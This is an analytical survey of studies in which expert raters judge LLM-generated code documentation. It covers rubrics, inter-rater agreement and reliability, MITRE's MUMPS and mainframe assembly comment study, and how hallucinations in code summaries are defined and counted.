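# Expert ratings of LLM-written documentation: hallucination, completeness, usefulness and inter-rater agreement

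## What expert raters are asked to judge

Software documentation is text that describes what a program does, how to use it and why its programmers built it that way. Programmers rely on it but dislike writing it, so much of it is missing or out of date. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce it from source code in seconds, usually in fluent prose. It is harder to tell whether that prose is true, covers what matters and helps anyone. A common test is to have people who know the programming language or the system score a sample, piece by piece. We call these people expert raters, each piece they score an item, and the written criteria they apply a rubric.

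### Kinds of documentation

Dvivedi, Vijay and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models for Code Documentation Generation*, sorted documentation by how much code it covers, from comments on single lines or blocks to descriptions of a whole function, a class or file, and a folder. Diggs, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, had experts score line or block comments for two old languages. More recently, *The Code of Theseus* (2026) covered a whole project, using LLMs to reconstruct its intent, requirements and architecture from its code. Most research deals with smaller units. Of the 29 studies that Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) reviewed in *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, 21 dealt with single functions or methods.

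The rater's job depends on the level of the documentation. A Java programmer who has never seen a project can check a function summary against a dozen lines of code. To check an architecture description, the same programmer would need to have helped write the project or to read a large part of it. There may be nobody left to ask about the code's intent, and the evaluation in *The Code of Theseus* checks only whether the code supports what the documentation says about it.

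A short, made-up Python function shows what a rater has to notice. It shortens a log file, the running record of a program's activity.

```python
def trim_log(path, max_lines=1000):
    with open(path) as f:
        lines = f.readlines()
    excess = len(lines) - max_lines
    if excess <= 0:
        return 0
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.writelines(lines[excess:])
    return excess
```

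Suppose the programmer's own comment, the original comment, was "Delete the oldest lines from the log file." Four LLM-written comments might be:

- Good: "Keeps only the last max_lines lines of the file, overwriting it in place, and returns how many lines it removed."
- False: "Delete the newest lines from the log file."
- Incomplete: "Returns the number of lines removed." This is true, but a programmer who relies on it will not learn that the function overwrites a file.
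- Useless: "Trims the log." This is also true, and anyone can see as much from the function's name.

The false comment differs from the original by one word, so a rater who skims will accept it. The useless comment is also incomplete, so a rater who scores completeness and usefulness separately may mark it down twice for one defect.

### Why researchers use people

Scoring by hand is slow, and for years researchers mostly avoided it by measuring word overlap. The best-known measure, BLEU, dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the new comment, finds what share of each also occurs in the original, and combines the four shares into one score, with a penalty for very short texts. The false comment above shares seven of its eight words with the original, five of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and two of its five runs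 of four. Its BLEU score is about 0.59 out of 1. The good comment shares four words of twenty and not a single pair, so it scores 0. (Many researchers smooth the formula so that one zero does not wipe out the whole score, but the order would stay the same.)

Researchers knew about this weakness in word-overlap metrics before LLMs became the usual way to summarize code. *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (Haque, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) points out that replacing "delete" with "add" reverses a comment's meaning while replacing it with "remove" does not, yet word overlap scores both changes the same. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) reports an earlier finding by Roy and colleagues that people saw no meaningful difference in quality between two systems whose metric scores differed by less than two points, and that BLEU was unreliable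 even for larger differences.

A better formula for comparing summaries with the original comments helps only so far, because the original comment may be poor. Haque and colleagues hired thirty professional Java programmers to judge 210 methods, each with either its original summary or one written by a small pre-LLM neural network. The programmers rated the network's summaries more accurate, at an average of 2.64 against 3.05 for the originals, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement that the summary was accurate) to 4 (strong disagreement). The originals did better on completeness, at 2.47 against 2.85. This is partly because the network tended to rephrase the method's name, which is a safe way to be accurate. Some code has no original comment to compare with. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) describes this as normal for old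 business systems written in COBOL, whose programmers have often retired.

Studies of LLMs have found the same problem. Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, compared three overlap measures with human scores for comments in Javadoc, the standard comment format for Java. ROUGE-L and METEOR had correlations of 0.49 and 0.30 with the human score, but BLEU had a correlation of −0.28, so it tended to fall as the human score rose. The BLEU result is especially odd because the raters were scoring equivalence to the original comment, which BLEU is meant to approximate. De Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025), in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, also found a negative association, −0.33, between BLEU and a technical writer's scores for product documentation at Nokia. Even so, 22 of the 29 studies in the review by Farjana and colleagues report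 at least one overlap measure.

Other automatic checks catch particular faults. *DocAgent* (2025) measures how many of the classes, functions and other code elements named in a comment exist in the project. This catches an invented function name, but not a comment that says "newest" instead of "oldest". Researchers also prompt LLMs to act as judges. *The Code of Theseus* used a GPT-6 model to rate the documents because ratings from project contributors would not scale to so many projects. Several research groups have compared such judges with human raters before relying on them, so human scores still matter when an LLM does most of the scoring.

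### A rating study, step by step

For their Javadoc study, Guelman and colleagues chose 142 classes and 273 methods from three popular open-source projects. They took only files newer than the models' training data, so no model could have memorised the original comments. Two of the researchers read those comments and replaced any that either of them thought inaccurate, about 6%. To generate the comments that people would rate, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, only the code of one class or method and a worked example.

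In one study, raters gave a comment 4 points if it was equivalent to the original, 3 if it needed minor changes to become equivalent, 2 if it needed major changes, and 1 if it was entirely incorrect. Dvivedi and colleagues used checklists for some criteria. They scored the completeness of a function's documentation out of five, with one point each for a clear purpose, described parameters, explained return values, documented errors and any additional notes.

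*PassSum* (2026) used five graduate students from outside the author team as raters, each with more than four years of Java experience and experience on at least two software projects. These requirements are typical of academic work, where "expert" often means someone with this background and less often an engineer who has maintained the system for a decade.

Having more than one rater score each item makes it possible to check their agreement, but it takes more work. In *Optimizing Knowledge Utilization for Multi-Intent Comment Generation with Large Language Models* (2025), six raters each scored all 300 comments on four criteria, for a total of 7,200 scores. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025), a study of comments on code changes, required less rating. Two raters divided 384 samples, and both rated 100 of them. Their agreement can be measured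 on those 100, but only one person judged each of the other 284. Some teams hold a pilot round first, as four raters did for *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025).

Raters who know that a machine wrote a comment may judge it too leniently or too harshly, so careful researchers hide the source. For *LLMCup* (2025), seven graduate students saw an LLM's comment and a human's side by side, unlabelled and in random order. They scored the LLM's higher for consistency with the code (4.14 against 3.81 out of 5) and very slightly higher for helpfulness (4.42 against 4.37). Guelman and colleagues could not have hidden the source, because raters must know which comment is the original to judge whether another is equivalent to it.

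The raters then score alone, and the researchers compute how well they agree. The two Javadoc raters produced 830 scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54. Kappa measures agreement after discounting matches expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two then met and settled each disagreement, and the published results use the settled scores. Of the 415 comments, 58.8% got a 4, 21.4% a 3, 17.1% a 2 and 2.7% a 1. The raters also judged 27.7% of the comments better than the originals. These comments are part of the 58.8%, so the two figures, which appear next to each other in the abstract, can't be added.

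When a study evaluates several systems, the last step is to compare their average ratings. *Optimizing Knowledge Utilization for Multi-Intent Comment Generation with Large Language Models* reports average accuracy ratings of 4.7 out of 5 for its own tool and 4.4 and 3.7 for the two competing tools.

### Who does the rating

Studies differ widely in whom they recruit as raters. The "two experts" mentioned in Guelman and colleagues' abstract were two of the paper's own authors, with six and seven years of experience as software engineers. Dvivedi and colleagues also rated the documentation themselves. Authors who rate have a stake in the outcome, though a fairly mild one in these two cases, since neither team was promoting its own model. The temptation to favor one system is stronger when the authors built it, so the six outside raters in *Optimizing Knowledge Utilization for Multi-Intent Comment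 Generation with Large Language Models* are a real safeguard.

*CIAO* (De Luca, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 22 developers, each about an architecture description of a project they had contributed to. Contributors can check details that outsiders can't, but each document had only one rater, so inter-rater agreement can't be computed. The Nokia study has the same limitation because it relied on a single technical writer. Among the studies that Farjana and colleagues tabulate, one had two experts annotate 25 functions and another had 50 participants, 30 of them students.

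### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement and reliability are different, though researchers often use the terms interchangeably. Agreement is the extent to which raters give the same item the same score. Reliability is how well the scores separate better items from worse ones, relative to the differences between raters. If two raters give every comment the top score, they agree completely, but their scores don't help anyone choose between comments. If one rater scores every comment exactly one point below the other, they never agree, but they rank the comments in the same order.

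In the study by Dvivedi and colleagues, two raters scored 36 pieces of documentation on five criteria and differed on 21 of the 180 comparisons, or 11.67%. The researchers present this as a check of inter-rater reliability, but a percentage of matching scores measures agreement. In the study as a whole, at least three quarters of the scores for accuracy and for relevance were the maximum. When scores are that concentrated, two raters will seldom differ, whether or not they can tell a good comment from a mediocre one. The researchers attribute the low figure partly to uniformly good documentation. Thirteen of the 21 disagreements concerned understandability, so the raters differed on more than a third of the items for that criterion, compared with 8 of 144 comparisons for the other four combined.

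Raters can agree closely on a score that is not valid, meaning that it does not measure what it is meant to measure. For example, the readability checklist that Dvivedi and colleagues used for files includes whether details such as author and date are present. Two raters will nearly always agree about that, but a date does not make a comment easier to read.

The Javadoc scale has a subtler problem of the same kind, because it measures how much of the original comment's content the LLM reproduced. For a method that reverses an array, the LLM wrote that it reverses the elements of the given array, which is correct. Guelman and colleagues gave this a 3 because the original also mentioned an equivalent call and said that this method was probably faster. Another comment, on a setting for a waiting period before shutdown, got a 2 for leaving out details, including the two-second default. That default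 is a constant in a different class, and the model had seen only the method. Reproducing the original overlaps with quality, but a rater could apply the scale with perfect consistency without learning whether a comment would help a programmer.

Low agreement does not prove that the raters did badly. Pairs of the thirty programmers in Haque and colleagues' study gave exactly the same rating only about 45% of the time. The researchers averaged the ratings rather than try to force a consensus, arguing that disagreement often reflects a valid diversity of opinion. That argument is reasonable for questions such as whether a summary leaves out something important, where a newcomer and a maintainer may both be right. It is weaker for accuracy, where checking the code can usually settle the question.

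## A study of comments for MUMPS and mainframe assembly code

Diggs and colleagues studied code in two old languages, MUMPS and IBM mainframe assembly. MUMPS dates from the 1960s and is still used in hospital record systems. Few programmers can read either language. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They posted the study in November 2024 and presented a shorter version at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE).

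The study evaluated comments from Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what LLMs can do with old code today, but the method is still useful. Two panels of experienced programmers used the same rubric to rate comments from these models, and the authors reported how reliable each panel's scores were. The MUMPS panel's scores were fairly reliable, while the assembly panel's scores barely distinguished one comment from another.

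### The two code bases

The MUMPS code comes from VistA, the health record system of the US Veterans Health Administration. The open-source version has more than 36,000 files. The authors used one module, Incomplete Records Tracking, which has 78 files and which they considered typical of the whole in its number of comments and routines. The assembly code is zFAM, an open-source program released by Walmart that stores and retrieves files on mainframes. It has only 12 files, but they are long.

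The original programmers commented the two programs very differently. The MUMPS module has 235 comments in 5,107 lines, or about one for every 22 lines. zFAM has 7,097 in 13,344 lines, which is more than one for every two lines. Each line of assembly usually holds a single instruction to the processor, so a comment there often describes one tiny step. Here is a made-up example, with the comment on the right:

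```
         LA    R5,1(,R5)      Step to the next character
```

The instruction adds 1 to register 5, one of the processor's small storage slots. An LLM might comment it as "Add 1 to register 5." That accurately and fully describes what the instruction does, but an assembly programmer can already see it from the code. The original comment gives the instruction's purpose, which isn't clear from the line alone.

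### How the models wrote the comments

The authors first replaced every original comment with a marker containing a random identifier. They then gave each model the code and asked for one comment per marker, in a structured format that a program could match to the markers. MITRE's *IT Modernization Pipeline and Roundtrip Code Conversion* likens the method to Mad Libs, the game in which players fill in the blanks of a story. The markers helped the models find the right place in the code, and supplying the identifiers kept the models from inventing their own. When a model skipped markers, the authors reran it until every marker had a comment.

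Some files were too long for a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the authors split the code into pieces. The windows ranged from 8,000 tokens (word fragments) for Llama 3 to 200,000 for Claude 3 Sonnet, but models with larger windows did not get better ratings. The authors expect context to matter more for summaries of whole routines, which have to explain how distant parts of the code relate.

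This design pairs every LLM comment with a human comment at the same spot, so the two can be compared directly. But it doesn't test whether the models can decide where a comment is needed, which matters in code with one comment every 22 lines. A marker also doesn't show how much code the missing comment described, which could have been just the next line or a block of twenty.

### The raters and the rubric

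The four people who rated the MUMPS comments had all worked in healthcare IT and together had more than 16 years of experience with the language. The five who rated the assembly comments had all worked extensively with IBM mainframes and old code, some for decades, so inexperience does not obviously explain their poor agreement.

The raters scored each comment from 1 to 4 on four qualities. In paraphrase, the rubric was:

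| Quality | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Everything stated is true | Mostly true | Mostly untrue | Entirely untrue |
| Readability | Well written | A few problems | Many problems | Unreadable |
| Completeness | Covers all essential functionality | Covers most of it | Covers little of it | Covers none of it |
| Usefulness | Helps an expert understand the code | Helps an average programmer | Covers only trivial functionality | Helps nobody |

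A high hallucination score means that the comment is true, which is easy to forget. The top two points on the usefulness scale differ in whom the comment helps rather than how much.

The MUMPS panel scored 177 of the original comments and 742 LLM comments in 3,093 evaluations, each being one rater's assessment of one comment. The assembly panel scored 127 original comments and 544 LLM comments in 2,268 evaluations. Those 127 are less than 2% of the original comments in zFAM, and the authors do not explain how they chose them.

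Not every rater scored every comment, partly because some did not finish their assignments. All four MUMPS raters scored 598 of 919 comments, which account for about 77% of the MUMPS evaluations. All five assembly raters scored only 120 of 671 comments, which account for about 26% of the assembly evaluations. The percentages of evaluations are higher than the shares of comments because each comment counts once for every rater who scored it. The authors calculated reliability from the ratings that panel members had in common, so they had much less data for assembly.

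The authors don't report whether the raters knew which comments came from people. The authors could have hidden this, because the raters judged every comment against the code rather than the original comment. Even then, an experienced rater might have guessed, because programmers' comments are often "sparse and obscure", as the authors describe them, and LLMs rarely write like that. Any bias for or against machine-written text would distort the comparison between LLMs and people more than comparisons among LLMs.

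### How reliable the scores were

The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between comments. It reports ICC(2,k), which applies to the panel's average score; a single rater's scores would be less reliable. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Quality | MUMPS, four raters | Assembly, five raters |
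|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.80) | 0.22 (−0.10 to 0.48) |
| Readability | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.69) | 0.16 (0 to 0.31) |
| Completeness | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91) | 0.21 (−0.15 to 0.48) |
| Usefulness | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.88) | 0.12 (printed as 0.17 to 0.37) |

The last interval can't be right as printed, because it does not contain the estimate of 0.12. A minus sign is probably missing, and the interval should run from −0.17 to 0.37. With that correction, all four assembly intervals reach zero or go below it, so the data are compatible with the panel's average scores carrying no information about which comments are better.

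The authors call the MUMPS reliability "moderate to good" and the assembly reliability poor. The gap between the panels is too large to be sampling error, since for every quality the MUMPS interval lies entirely above the assembly interval. The cause is harder to identify because the raters, the language, the program and the density of comments all differed, although the rubric and the models were the same.

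For the MUMPS comments, raters agreed more about usefulness (0.85) than about hallucination (0.73), even though they could check whether a comment was true against the code. This doesn't necessarily mean that they were bad at spotting false statements. Most of the comments scored high for truth, and having so little variation between them may have lowered the agreement figure.

The paper attributes the assembly figures to the difficulty of measuring comment quality, since even very experienced people have different ideas of what makes a comment useful or readable. It adds that the experts had trouble defining a good assembly comment at all. This explanation is plausible for usefulness. In the made-up example above, one expert might accept "Add 1 to register 5" as a complete description, while another might think it misses the point of the line. The explanation is less convincing for hallucination,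 because the rubric covers only how much of the comment is true, and agreement among the assembly experts was still only 0.22. The paper does not test the explanation, for instance by asking raters to justify scores on which they differed. It also describes no practice round and no discussion to settle disagreements, both of which other research teams have used.

### What the experts thought of the comments

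The study started with three hypotheses. The first was that experts would find the LLM comments both comparable to the original ones and good in absolute terms, with averages above 7 out of 10. The other two were that various automatic measures would not correlate well with the experts' ratings.

The averages are out of 10, although the raters used a scale from 1 to 4, and the authors do not give the conversion. If they divided by four, 7 out of 10 corresponds to 2.8 on the rubric. If they rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became zero, it corresponds to 3.1.

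On MUMPS, the models generally scored above 8 for truth and readability, with GPT-4 Turbo reaching 9.1 for truth. All four models' comments scored clearly higher for readability than the original programmers' comments. Scores for completeness were lower, with only Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo above 7, and only Claude 3 Sonnet scored above 7 for usefulness. Mixtral and Llama 3 scored well below the original comments for both completeness and usefulness.

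Most of the assembly scores were considerably lower. No model averaged above 7 except for readability, where GPT-4 Turbo got 7.65 and Llama 3 got 7.28. All four models scored below the original comments for truth, with Llama 3 averaging 6.53 against 7.31 for the originals.

The authors consider part (a) confirmed for both languages and part (b) confirmed for MUMPS only. Both verdicts are generous. Part (b) required averages above 7, and by the authors' own account five of the sixteen MUMPS averages (four models on four qualities) fell short. For part (a), the authors did not decide in advance how close to the originals counts as comparable, so they could describe Llama 3's 6.53 as close to 7.31. They may be right that a gap of that size doesn't matter much.

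The abstract describes the LLM comments for both languages as "generally hallucination-free, complete, readable, and useful compared to ground-truth comments", and adds that assembly "poses challenges". This is a fair summary of the truth and readability results for MUMPS. For assembly, it holds only relative to the original comments, which the experts did not think very accurate either. "Hallucination-free" sounds like an absolute claim, which does not fit comments that average 6.53 out of 10 for truth. The body of the paper states more bluntly that the assembly comments got poor ratings almost across the board.

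*EvoGraph* (2025), a paper about software that LLMs rewrite step by step, cites the study as evidence of "usable, low-hallucination comment generation" in both MUMPS and mainframe assembly. It mentions the weak correlations with automatic metrics but omits the low assembly scores and the low agreement among the assembly raters.

The 7.31 is odd because it suggests that working programmers filled a published program with partly untrue comments. Some comments may have gone out of date when someone changed the code without updating them, or some raters may have given a 3 to any comment they could not fully verify. With a reliability of 0.22, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

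### Automatic measures against the experts

The researchers also looked for measures a computer could calculate to predict the ratings. For their second hypothesis, they used measures that need no original comment. Some measure the complexity of the code, such as cyclomatic complexity, which reflects the number of separate paths through a program. Others measure the work of producing the comments, such as processing time and cost. For MUMPS, they also counted "pain points", language features that make code hard to follow, such as commands that jump to another part of the program.

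None of these measures predicted the ratings well. No correlation on the assembly code was statistically significant. Many on MUMPS were, but they were small. The largest in the authors' table is −0.25, meaning that comments were slightly less complete in files with more jumps and deletions of variables. The pain-point measure has one value for a whole file, so it cannot be used to distinguish good comments from bad ones in the same file. The authors also ran 84 of these correlations without correcting for the number of tests, and about four would pass the usual threshold by chance. They warn readers not to rely on any single correlation.

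They also make a mistake in reporting these results. In the text, they give a correlation of −0.33 between processing time and usefulness, and suggest that the longer a model spends on a comment, the less useful the comment is. Their table has −0.05 for assembly and −0.13 for MUMPS, and doesn't include −0.33.

The third hypothesis concerned the comments themselves. Three of the measures, BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, are overlap measures, though chrF compares characters instead of words. A fourth, embedding similarity, uses an OpenAI model to turn each comment into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists. The Flesch and Gunning Fog formulas estimate reading difficulty from the length of words and sentences. This table gives the strongest correlation that each measure had with any of the four expert ratings:

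| Measure | MUMPS | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.11 (completeness) | 0.15 (completeness) |
| ROUGE | 0.16 (usefulness) | 0.11 (hallucination; not significant) |
| chrF | 0.23 (completeness) | 0.27 (completeness) |
| Embedding similarity | 0.34 (usefulness) | 0.33 (completeness) |
| Flesch | −0.10 (completeness, readability) | 0.24 (hallucination) |
| Gunning Fog | −0.11 (readability) | 0.26 (hallucination) |

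The best correlation, 0.34, means embedding similarity accounts for about 12% of the variance in the usefulness ratings. The authors consider it the most promising of the measures, but it is far too weak to replace a rater. Like the three overlap measures, it uses the original comment as the standard, and the experts had doubts about the original comments in zFAM.

The two reading-difficulty formulas show how confusing the name of the hallucination scale can be. The authors write that harder-to-read assembly comments tend to contain more hallucinations, citing the correlations of 0.24 and 0.26. But a high score on their rubric means a true comment. Unless they reversed the scale for this one analysis, the positive correlations mean that experts found those comments slightly more truthful. (The signs are puzzling in another way. The Flesch formula printed in the paper gives higher values to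 easier text and Gunning Fog gives higher values to harder text, so one would expect them to point in opposite directions. They don't.)

The authors conclude that both hypotheses hold for both languages. Unreliable ratings make this conclusion too easy to reach for assembly, because they correlate weakly with anything, including a perfect measure of quality. The authors partly concede this, suggesting that disagreement among the assembly raters may have lowered the correlations. Still, embedding similarity had statistically significant correlations with the assembly ratings for truth (0.31) and completeness (0.33), so unless those results are flukes, the ratings contained some signal.

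### What MITRE did next

MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025), a short summary of the wider project, repeats the finding that automatic measures do not match experts' perception of quality, and concludes that they are therefore unsuitable for judging it. It recommends using LLMs only under close supervision when modernizing an agency's critical systems.

Two follow-up papers from June 2025 share many of the same authors. Neither repeats the expert ratings, so the low assembly reliability remains unexplained. The first, *Impact of Comments on LLM Comprehension of Legacy Code* (Sabetto, Escamilla and colleagues, 2025), replaces ratings with multiple-choice quizzes, which have right answers. It tests how well LLMs understand one file of zFAM with different sets of comments. When the researchers replaced all the file's comments with a description of a basketball simulation, the average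 score on ten questions about the code fell from 73% to 61%, and GPT-4 described the program as a tool for predicting a basketball season. False comments may therefore mislead an LLM that later translates the code.

The models averaged 75% on the harder quiz without seeing the code, against 84% when they saw it without comments. Sabetto and colleagues infer that the file was probably in the models' training data. The 75% doesn't prove this, because some questions asked what particular commands mean, which a model could answer from a general knowledge of assembly. But zFAM is public, and the quizzed models came from the same four families as those in the earlier rating study. If the models in that study had seen zFAM before, they had probably seen its original comments too, which may have inflated their assembly scores.

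The second paper, *Can LLMs Replace Humans During Code Chunking?* (Glasz, Escamilla and colleagues, 2025), rates the same four qualities but uses GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet as judges instead of humans. It studies how best to divide long files before giving them to an LLM. The MUMPS module and Walmart code are the same, but the LLMs summarized whole routines or sections instead of commenting on lines. Glasz and colleagues began with a four-point scale like the experts' but found the judges' scores too generous. They switched to a 100-point scale, asked for reasons and told the judge to be a "hard grader". They report that the judges scored more accurately on the longer scale, but don't say what standard they compared the scores with.

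GPT-4o scored each summary ten times, in a run of 1.28 million requests that took 37 days and cost $8,547. The ICC(2,k) was 0.960 for MUMPS and 0.908 for assembly. These figures measure how consistently one model repeated its own judgements, so they are not directly comparable to the experts' 0.22 for hallucination in assembly comments, which measures how well five people agreed with one another. A model that made the same mistake every time would also score close to 1.

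The assembly summaries averaged at least 90 out of 100 for truth, whichever model wrote them and however the code was divided. In the earlier study, no model averaged above 7 out of 10. Summaries may be easier to get right than comments on single instructions, or GPT-4o may grade more leniently than a mainframe veteran, even when told to be strict. Glasz and colleagues had no experts score the summaries, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They nevertheless conclude that dividing the code with an LLM makes comments up to 10% more useful "to human developers".

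## Hallucination: deciding whether documentation is false

MITRE's assembly panel could check each comment against the code, but its ratings of whether the comments were true had an inter-rater reliability of only 0.22. Raters can disagree because one of them missed an error or because they define errors differently.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in the documentation that is false about the thing documented or unsupported by it. In *ETF*, a study of LLM-written summaries of Java code, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the code and extrinsic if it can't be verified against the code. For example, the made-up function `trim_log` shortens a log file by removing its oldest lines. "Deletes the newest lines" would be an intrinsic hallucination. "Runs every night" would be an extrinsic one, because somebody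 may well have scheduled that, but nothing in the function shows it.

Other researchers use the word more narrowly. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial products that turn a recorded medical consultation into a written note. They counted something as a hallucination only if it had no basis in the recording, such as "no chest pain" when chest pain never came up. If the patient said a year and the note recorded a week, they counted that as a factual inaccuracy. Hallucinations made up 7.8% of all errors and factual inaccuracies 8.3%, so a definition that covered both would have roughly doubled the hallucination count. The distinction is also hard to apply consistently. One of their examples of a hallucination is a note that recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker, but if the recording made clear that the patient didn't smoke, this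 was a factual inaccuracy by their own definitions.

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, separate hallucinations from ordinary errors by their origin, attributing hallucinations to confident guessing without grounds. They concede that the two are hard to tell apart. It is nearly impossible for a rater, who sees what the model wrote but not how it got there, and raters at a Dutch bank did find "incorrect" and "hallucination" hard to separate. When people score documentation, it makes more sense to count a factual error as a hallucination, whether the model misread the code or invented something. Mistakes that don't make a false claim about the code, such as a misspelling, don't count.

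A definition of "unsupported" also needs to specify what the rater may look at. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied LLM comments on proposed code changes at the software company Atlassian, and judged each comment against the change alone. In their example, the change affects only how a program waits for a user's record, but the LLM warns of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input. The warning is a hallucination because the changed lines contain no database query. However, the function that fetches the record might build an unsafe query elsewhere, in which case the warning would be true but still count as a hallucination. The researchers also allow a well-grounded comment to count as a hallucination if it goes beyond the scope of the change, so the term covers relevance as well as truth.

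### Four hard cases

Suppose the programmer wrote `trim_log` because a web page that displays the log had become slow. The function keeps the last `max_lines` lines (1,000 by default), overwrites the file and returns the number of lines it removed. Here are four comments that an LLM might write about it:

1. "Keeps only the last max_lines lines, to comply with data-retention rules."
2. "Keeps the last 500 lines by default."
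3. "Reads the log file and returns how many lines it has over the limit."
4. "Raises FileNotFoundError if the file does not exist."

The comment about data retention correctly describes what the code does but gives the wrong reason for it. The programmer knows the reason is false. An outsider doesn't, but can see that nothing in the code supports it, so both should mark it as a hallucination. If the rubric covered only false statements, the outsider would have no grounds to object. *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (2025) likewise treats unverifiable content in LLM comments as hallucination. Some statements of purpose can be fairly inferred from the code, though, such as "to limit the number of lines in the log".

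The comment about 500 lines might have been true last year, before somebody raised the default. It is false of the current code, so it is a hallucination even if the model only repeated an old comment. Maharaj and colleagues found a similar case in which Llama 3 70B described a method's input as a list of name-value pairs, apparently because a disabled line of code suggested that format. A rubric that also scores the original comments has to treat their outdated statements the same way, and raters need to know which version of the code to check against.

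Everything in the comment about reading the log is true, but it makes a function that deletes lines sound like a harmless count. This is an omission, which belongs under completeness and is not a hallucination by the definition. Some raters will still lower the comment's score for truth because it leaves the reader with a false belief, so the rubric should specify whether they should do this.

The last comment names an error that appears nowhere in the function. The comment is true because Python's `open` raises that error when it tries to open a missing file for reading, and an expert rater is supposed to know this. A rater who looks for support only in the code would wrongly judge the comment false. Some automatic checks would make the same mistake, such as the one Maharaj and colleagues built, which sometimes flagged accurate details because they were not explicit in the code.

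### Three ways to score one comment

Even raters who agree on the definition can get different results, depending on whether they give the whole comment one rating, count its false statements or check each code entity it names. Consider this longer comment on the same function:

"`trim_log` opens the file at `path` and counts its lines. If there are more than `max_lines` (1,000 by default), it deletes the newest ones, saves the rest and returns `excess`, the number deleted."

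The documentation makes about seven statements: that the function opens the file, counts the lines, acts only if the count exceeds a limit, sets that limit to 1,000 by default, deletes the newest lines, saves the rest and returns the number deleted. Only the statement that it deletes the newest lines is clearly false.

| Way of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| One rating for the whole comment, on MITRE's scale | 3 out of 4 ("mostly true") |
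| Count of false statements | 1 of 7 |
| Named entities that exist | 4 of 4 |
| Named entities described correctly | 4 of 4, or 2 of 4 |

A single rating is quick, but it doesn't record what was wrong, and raters have to decide how much the error matters. One rater might give a 2 because a programmer mainly needs to know which lines disappear.

The count shows where the error is, but it depends on how the rater divides the text. "Saves the rest" is arguably false too, because "the rest" here means the oldest lines, and the function saves the newest. That would make the count two of seven.

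The last row has two results because Maharaj and colleagues gave their raters ambiguous instructions. They first told raters to judge whether a sentence accurately describes the entity it mentions. The comment describes `max_lines` and `excess` accurately, so both pass. But they defined the "correct" label by whether the sentence correctly describes the code. The comment's second sentence doesn't, so both entities fail under that definition.

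Researchers can also turn a count into a yes-or-no verdict. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues label a whole comment a hallucination if it contains even one unsupported claim, and they count a partly correct claim as unsupported. The `trim_log` comment is a hallucination under that rule, but it might rate "mostly aligned", the second-best score, on the five-point scale they wrote for an LLM judge.

Their strict rule produced good agreement. Two software engineering researchers independently labelled 143 comments in three rounds. After each round they discussed their differences, and a third researcher broke ties. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.81 and then 0.84. They judged 32 of the comments (22%) to be hallucinated. The raters had little room to disagree, since a change averaged only 52 lines and nothing outside it counted as evidence. But a strict rule makes longer comments more likely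 to fail, because each extra claim is another that could be wrong.

### Labelling every entity: the ETF dataset

Maharaj and colleagues produced one of the most detailed sets of expert labels for code summaries. They had seven LLMs describe Java methods from public projects, including each method's inputs and outputs, its business purpose and how it works. The eight raters had at least a master's degree in computer science and averaged more than four years of Java experience.

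For each class, variable, function or other entity in a summary, a rater read the sentences that mentioned it and marked them correct, incorrect or irrelevant (not really about that entity). The raters also graded each whole summary good, fair or poor. Checking a summary often meant searching online documentation and took 30 minutes or more on average, so the researchers kept only about a tenth of the data for labelling.

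The finished dataset has 411 summaries and 9,933 labelled entities:

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,024 | 90.8% |
| Incorrect | 303 | 3.1% |
| Irrelevant | 606 | 6.1% |

The incorrect entities appear in 130 summaries, or 31.6% of the total, so the hallucination rate is 3% when counted by entity and 32% when counted by summary. A summary has about 24 entities on average, so if the errors had fallen at random, roughly half of the summaries would contain at least one. The errors evidently cluster, probably because one mistake about a method leads the model to describe several of its parts wrongly.

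The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated if it had at least one incorrect entity. They justify this by noting that summaries graded fair or poor averaged 1.33 incorrect entities. But the 130 hallucinated summaries averaged 2.3. If both averages come from the same data, the summaries that the experts graded fair or poor can't be exactly the ones in which they found incorrect entities, so their overall impressions differed from their detailed labels, as in the made-up example.

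The researchers measured agreement by having two sets of raters independently label 4,354 of the entities, from 222 summaries. Cohen's kappa was 0.72, and two other experts settled the conflicts. This is a good result, especially as rare errors tend to lower kappa. But it doesn't show how well the raters agreed about falsehood, because the kappa seems to cover all three labels and "irrelevant" was twice as common as "incorrect". Some of the agreement could be about whether a sentence concerned the entity. The researchers didn't measure agreement on the other 5,579 entities, which were more than half of the total.

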